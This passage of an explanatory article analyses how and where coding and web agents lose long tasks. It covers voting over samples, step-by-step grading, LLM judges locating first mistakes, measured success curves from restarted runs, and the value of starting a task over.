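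The method depends on different samples making different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two rounds of answers had no errors in common. To keep samples from making the same mistakes, the team discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. With these rules and a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one difficult move took 18 rounds of voting.

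Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where voting over several samples per turn from Gemma3 12B brought only a marginal gain. Those samples all followed the same history, which probably made them prone to the same mistakes.

The success also required steps that can be separated completely. The position of the disks contains everything the model needs to know about the past, and the strategy determines the one correct next move. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two samples rarely agree on a whole series of moves. Voting also requires the correct answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one. If the model usually prefers the same wrong move, more votes make that move more likely to win.

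### From controlled steps to agents

An agent's history has the same features that hurt performance in these experiments: it grows with every web page and error message, much of it is irrelevant to the next step, and it contains the agent's own mistakes. The same step can therefore probably become harder for agents too when it is part of a longer task, but the size of this effect is much less certain. Zhao tested two fairly small open-weight models on one kind of calculation, and the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' study resisted planted errors that hurt other models' performance.

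Real agents' runs show some sign of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found similar behaviour in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgement. An agent can also repeat a failed search because it can't come up with a better one, rather than because of self-conditioning.

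The remedies are harder to apply to agents because the experiments supplied information known to be correct. Zhao restarted the calculation from a correct value, and Serval's reminders always gave the true count. A scaffold can shorten an agent's history, restate the current goal before each step or hand part of the work to a fresh copy of the model. But an agent that summarises its own work may pass on a mistake, as one did in the acne question when it took 100 as the enrolment figure, and a fresh start then doesn't help. Software projects with good tests come closest to providing verified starting points.

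Splitting a task into single steps also requires knowing the steps in advance. In the Towers of Hanoi, the prompt included the strategy. An agent looking for a fault in an unfamiliar program has to work out each step from what it has seen so far, and the clue it needs may be in a file it opened fifty actions earlier. Cutting that history would remove the clue along with the irrelevant text. Several next actions may also be reasonable, so votes would be split between them even if none were wrong.

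Agents have advantages that the models in these experiments lacked. They can write a short program to add 2,000 numbers or solve the Towers of Hanoi, which replaces thousands of risky steps with a few. They also get error messages and can try again, whereas most of these experiments counted the first mistake as final. The experiments therefore don't show how steeply agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. They also don't measure how often an agent fails because it chose a bad plan or lacked a fact, since the researchers deliberately removed both causes.

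## Where in a run the task is lost

In the controlled experiments, every step had one correct result, so a program could find the first error. The point of failure is harder to find in runs on real tasks, because an agent may open a useless file, correct itself and still succeed, or it may spend forty steps on an idea that seemed reasonable at first. Researchers have looked for it by comparing the lengths of runs, grading each step, marking the first mistake and restarting agents partway through.

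### Stuck agents keep going

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, all three coding agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus) took more steps in failed runs than in successful ones on both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The difference ranged from 12.6% for SWE-agent on Lite to 82.5% for OpenHands on Verified.

Failure probably lengthened many of these runs, as it did for the agent that kept waiting for Alex Turner. In one task, Prometheus had to fix a faulty polynomial division. It reproduced the error, attributed it to the wrong part of the code and went through several rounds of reasoning without reconsidering. Task difficulty may also explain part of the gap, since each agent tried each task only once.

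In most failed runs, the agent found the right part of the project but got the details of the repair wrong. In 59% to 81% of failed runs, depending on the agent and the task set, it edited every file that the human repair changed.

In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that length is a poor predictor of success when different models are compared. They gave five models 51 tasks, each of which was to install a research paper's software on a bare machine so that one of the paper's experiments would run.

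| Model | Steps per run | Success rate | Tokens per successful run (millions) | Tokens per failed run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 51.0% | 1.63 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 47.1% | 1.84 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8 | 27.5% | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| Grok 4.20 | 15.2 | 11.8% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.7 | 7.8% | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The two weakest models took the fewest steps, but every model used more tokens when it failed than when it succeeded. In failed runs, agents retried or kept waiting after 57% of the commands that didn't work, compared with 41% in successful runs.

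Agents can also fail by stopping too early. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended the run itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It tested its installation on a toy model, recorded a success and stopped, but the paper's experiment needed a package it had never installed. GPT-5.4 Mini stopped early so often that its failed runs averaged 5.8 minutes, compared with 10.2 minutes for its successful ones.

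Both kinds of failure also appear in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 questions that agents answer with a geochemistry simulator in at most 24 steps. In one setup, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave no answer to 150 of the questions, mainly because it ran out of steps while looking through the simulator's output. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more often committed to an answer too soon.

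### Grading every step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks from four benchmarks, including GAIA. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. A neutral step is a reasonable attempt that achieves little, such as following a valid link to a page that fails to load.

| GAIA runs | Failed | Successful |
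|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 167 | 83 |
| Average steps per run | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Correct steps | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Neutral steps | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Wrong steps | 62.6% | 12.4% |

There was roughly one wrong step for every two successful GAIA runs, so many errors on these tasks do not make the run fail. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that a single mistake rarely causes failure on METR's tasks.

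Fan and colleagues infer from the much higher share of wrong steps in failed runs that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, not because of a single wrong action. That inference is doubtful because, under their labelling rule, every later step that depends on a wrong step also counts as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent makes one mistake at step 3 of an eight-step run and never notices it, six of the eight steps (75%) can count as wrong. A single early error in each failed run could therefore produce the 62.6%.

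The position of the first wrong step is more informative because the rule doesn't affect it. On GAIA, a large share of first errors came at step 1, often because the agent wrote an invalid tool request or had no workable plan for the search. In the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. The cluster at the start of GAIA runs suggests that the opening step is unusually risky for some of these models. If every step carried the same small risk, step 1 would be only slightly more likely than step 2 to contain the first error.

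The share of correct steps is a misleading measure of an agent's ability. The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it quit hard tasks early and had fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Looking for the first mistake

Several projects try to identify the step at which a run first went wrong. Shen and colleagues describe three of them. Who&When (2025) covers multi-agent systems, and strong models seldom named the exact step where the failure began. AgentDebug (2025) sorts failures into types and gives the agent feedback on the root cause to help it recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses Traverse, a collection with labels for several thousand failed runs. The paper also reports that leading models were poor at finding where a run first went wrong, and it describes Scout, a model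 trained to reproduce the labels.

In all three, the reference comes from a person, or a language model acting as a judge, reading the record. Traverse's instructions define an error as a thought or action that is wrong given the evidence available at that point, leads the task in an incorrect direction and contributes directly to the failure. The judge must return the number of the earliest such step, or report that there is none.

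Judges often fail to match the human labels. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, agreed with the annotators about the first wrong step in 65.8% of runs. The figure counts runs in which both found no error as agreement.

Shen and colleagues gave Traverse's instructions to four OpenAI models. The models read 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and ten successful ones, without being told which were which. They also read 20 of the runs three times.

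| Judge | Failed runs in which it found no mistake (of 47) | Successful runs in which it found a mistake (of 10) | Runs with the same answer three times (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| o3 | 13 | 3 | 5 |

The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs, probably because of their common origin. The next closest pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed on 21. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 all gave the same answer for only three runs.

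Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software background each labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones from pages that hid the results. Both were more cautious, and the person found a mistake in one successful run and Claude in none. But they agreed on only 15 of the 30 failed runs.

Some of this disagreement arises because "first mistake" is ambiguous. Suppose an agent suspects the wrong function at step 10, says so at step 17, edits the function at step 30 and sees a test fail at step 35. A careful reader could defend any of these steps as the first mistake. Adding more readers won't settle it, because they would all be interpreting the same text.

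### Measuring the chance of success at each step

Shen and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which the agent's own chance of success fell. They put the agent back into the middle of a failed run, let it continue many times and counted how often it succeeded. The prefix value after step t, written V(t), is the chance of success from that point with the steps that remain. A failed run starts at V(0), the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and ends at zero. The drop at step t is

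V(t − 1) − V(t)

and over a whole failed run the drops, minus any rises, add up to V(0). Dividing a drop by V(0) gives the step's share of the loss in that run, whereas the logarithmic shares in the product rule describe the steps of a task in general.

The main agent was the Qwen3.6-27B coding agent from the repeated runs, and the failed runs came from tasks it had solved only sometimes. To restore the state of a run, Shen and colleagues started a fresh copy of the software project and repeated the recorded commands, checking after each one that the output and the changed files matched the recording. About three quarters of the runs passed this check. The researchers left out the rest, which contained commands whose output changes each time, such as ones that print random codes. The remaining 47 runs came from 18 tasks.

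They measured each curve in stages:

1. They ran eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that and from the step before the end.
2. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between two neighbouring points, they tested points in between until they had narrowed the drop to a single step.
3. They raised the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
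4. They looked for the point of no return, the earliest step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15% and stayed there. No successes in 24 continuations met this standard, but one success did not.
5. They ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each step that a judge had labelled.

This took 331 continuations per failed run on average, or 15,576 in total. The first stage alone would be too noisy, because with eight continuations a true chance of 50% can easily come out as 25% or 75%.

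One of the curves comes from a fault in how Matplotlib, a plotting library, spaces figures. By step 5, the agent had confirmed the fault and read the code for the right class, SubFigure. Of 32 continuations from that point, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the cause must be in another class, GridSpec, and searched for that class's file. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search changed nothing in the project, and the agent could have ignored the result, but the history that the model read before each later step now contained a wrong diagnosis.

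Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent first explained the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, marked step 49, a test that passed.

### Early losses

Agents mostly lost these tasks while working out what was wrong, before they tried to fix it. The decisive step, the one with the largest drop, came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the project. The agent was reading something in 81% of decisive steps, though reading also made up 75% of all steps. Edits made up 6% of decisive steps.

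The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step. In Shen and colleagues' run-by-run figures, the 47 failed runs lasted 78 steps on average and passed the point of no return at step 43, so nearly half of their length came after the task was effectively lost. This is direct evidence that failure lengthens runs.

The 100-step limit affects the measured position of the decisive step. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so its chance of success can fall simply because it has fewer steps in which to finish. Shen and colleagues checked this on ten runs by giving every continuation the full 100 steps. In the first-stage results, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four.

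### Sharp drops and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if the largest drop accounts for at least half of the curve's total decline, and "erosion" otherwise. They first smoothed each curve so that it never rises, because random noise creates many small false drops.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on all 150 tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
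| One sharp drop | 17 (36%) | 20 (33%) |
| Gradual loss | 30 (64%) | 40 (67%) |
| Median position of the decisive step | 28% | 27% |
| Continuations that ran out of steps | 31% | 58% |

The two agents have almost the same split, but the second agent's results are harder to interpret because so many of its continuations ran out of steps. In ten runs where Shen and colleagues gave it the full 100 steps, the decisive step moved later every time. Some of its gradual losses may therefore be due to slowness rather than a series of bad decisions.

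Time pressure doesn't explain the result for the main agent. Of the 29 runs in which it submitted an answer before the limit, 12 had a sharp drop and 17 had a gradual loss.

The threshold for calling a failure sharp is low. In four of the 17 sharp failures, the largest drop made up only about half of the loss. It made up at least 90% in just three of the 47 runs, and one of those started with only a 5% chance of success. But the method misclassified about 12% of artificial single-drop curves as gradual and only 1% of gradual curves as sharp, so the true share of sharp failures may be somewhat above 36%.

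A single wrong idea can cause a gradual loss. In a run on SymPy, an algebra program, the agent succeeded in six of eight continuations from step 5. At step 7 it formed the idea that a function called "cancel" was producing invalid numbers, and it still succeeded in 20 of 32 continuations from there. Its chance of success then fell over the next twenty steps as it pursued the idea, until it passed the point of no return at step 28. For a while the agent could still have dropped the idea, but each further step spent on it made that less likely or left less time to recover.

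### Judges and the measured drops

The four judges gave 188 answers on the 47 failed runs. In 26 answers, they found no mistake. In the other 162, they chose a step before the decisive one 67 times, a step between the decisive one and the point of no return 45 times, and a step after the point of no return 43 times. They chose the decisive step only seven times, in three runs.

This comparison is harsh because the measured decisive step is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the curves they had found, it picked the same step again only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Even a perfect judge would often disagree with the measurement. But agreement on seven out of 188 is only 4%, far too low for noise alone to explain.

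Shen and colleagues measured the agent's chance of success before and after 95 distinct steps that the judges had named. These measurements don't depend on finding the decisive step. The measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of the steps (67%), fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by more at four. Sixteen continuations on each side of a step are enough to detect a drop of about 30 points but can easily miss one of 10, so the result rules out large losses at most of these steps but not small ones.

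The labels have some value. On average, 16% of the loss fell within one step of the two GPT-6 models' labels, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. The figure was 9% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for o3. The GPT-6 models tended to mark the step where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis, while the older models tended to mark the later step where it acted on one. In a run on Requests, a Python library for web traffic, the GPT-6 models marked step 24, where the agent adopted a wrong explanation for a proxy fault. The largest drop came one step later. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, where the agent applied its repair, six steps after the point of no return.

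A step can also be a real mistake without lowering the prefix value, which measures a step against what the same agent would usually do next. If the agent always misreads a certain instruction, its chance of success is already low before it reaches that instruction, and misreading it doesn't lower the chance further. A human expert would still rightly call that step an error. Judging whether a step is wrong is different from measuring whether it lowered the chance of success, so low agreement between the judges and the curves doesn't show that the judges misunderstood the code.

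### What starting again gains

If the chance of success drops sharply early in a run, it may be better to abandon the run and start the task over with the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step at which starting over is expected to succeed at least ten percentage points more often than continuing. They used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting.

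| When the agent starts afresh | Success on runs that had failed | Success on a random run of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| At o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% | 37% |

Restarting from the measured point raises expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while using any judge's labels lowers it. But the comparison favours the measured point, because Shen and colleagues had curves only for failed runs and so assumed that a controller using the curves would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. They made no such assumption for the judges. The GPT-6 models found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and acting on any of those labels would have discarded a likely success.

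On failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels do slightly better than the measured restart point, and a fresh start after step 10 does better still. If a run is certain to fail, almost any early restart helps. But no method in the study offers a practical way to recognise failing runs without also stopping good ones, because a curve requires hundreds of continuations and a set of tests to check whether each one succeeded.

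Shen and colleagues then tested real restarts. Of the 47 runs, 30 had a restart point, and for each of these they started the task again from scratch eight times, with only the remaining steps available. These 240 new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with the 45% predicted from the recorded runs and an estimated 26% for continuing without a restart.

The average combines two different groups. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where starting afresh and carrying on are the same, so the apparent advantage of restarting was noise. The new runs in this group succeeded 26% of the time, almost exactly the estimate for carrying on. In the other 17 runs, a fresh start succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for carrying on. That estimate may be a little low, because the method picks restart points where the estimate happens to be low, but this selection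 alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The estimated gain for the second agent was smaller, from 0.45 to 0.50. A weaker agent that needs more steps has less to gain from a fresh start with fewer steps. Shen and colleagues give this result little weight because so many continuations ran out of steps.

### Testing the weakest-step explanation

Because of the product rule, a sharp drop in the curves is not straightforward evidence that one hard step decides the outcome, nor is a gradual loss straightforward evidence against it.

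If every error is final, the prefix value is the product of the success rates of the remaining steps. It rises with each correct step and falls to zero at the first error. In a 20-step task with a 95% success rate per step, it starts at 36%, reaches 60% after ten correct steps and drops to zero if the eleventh goes wrong. Every failed run therefore has one sharp drop, even though all the steps are equally hard.

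A weak step can be recognized by comparing runs, because they tend to break at the same place. In the earlier task with nine steps at 99% and one at 60%, about 85% of failed runs break at the weak step. If all ten steps are at 94%, no step accounts for more than 13% of the failures. The 17 sharp drops are therefore compatible with both explanations. The 30 gradual losses fit neither explanation in its simplest form, because the agent still had some chance of success after the first damaging step.

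Shen and colleagues measured several failed runs for most tasks. The decisive steps were 6, 35 and 86 in three runs on one Django task, and 39, 48 and 50 in three runs on another. These numbers only weakly suggest that the first set of runs failed through scattered bad luck and the second through a common obstacle, because the agent takes a different route each time and could adopt the same wrong idea at step 6 in one run and at step 35 in another. Finding out would require comparing the decisions themselves across runs of the same task, but the four runs that Shen and colleagues describe step by step come from four different tasks.

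A step can decide one run without being a general weakness of the agent. On a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the agent succeeded in six of its first eight attempts. In one of the failures, its chance of success fell to zero at step 19, though none of the four judges found a mistake anywhere in the run. When the agent restarted the task from the beginning with the 81 steps that remained, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. Because the agent usually avoids whatever ruined that run at step 19, extra training on that step would achieve little, whereas a second attempt usually works.

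In the opposite case, where an agent can never get past a certain step, its prefix value is zero from the start, so the curve shows no drop. Shen and colleagues excluded such tasks for this reason, including the 28 that the agent failed in all eight attempts. Their results therefore cover only tasks of middling difficulty for the two related open-weight models they tested, and leave out the tasks most likely to contain an impossible step. All the tasks were in software repair.

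For those tasks, researchers would have to supply the suspected step instead of repeating it. For example, they could give the agent the correct diagnosis and see whether it then completes the repair. If it does, the diagnosis was the obstacle, but if it still fails, the rest of the task is also too hard for it.
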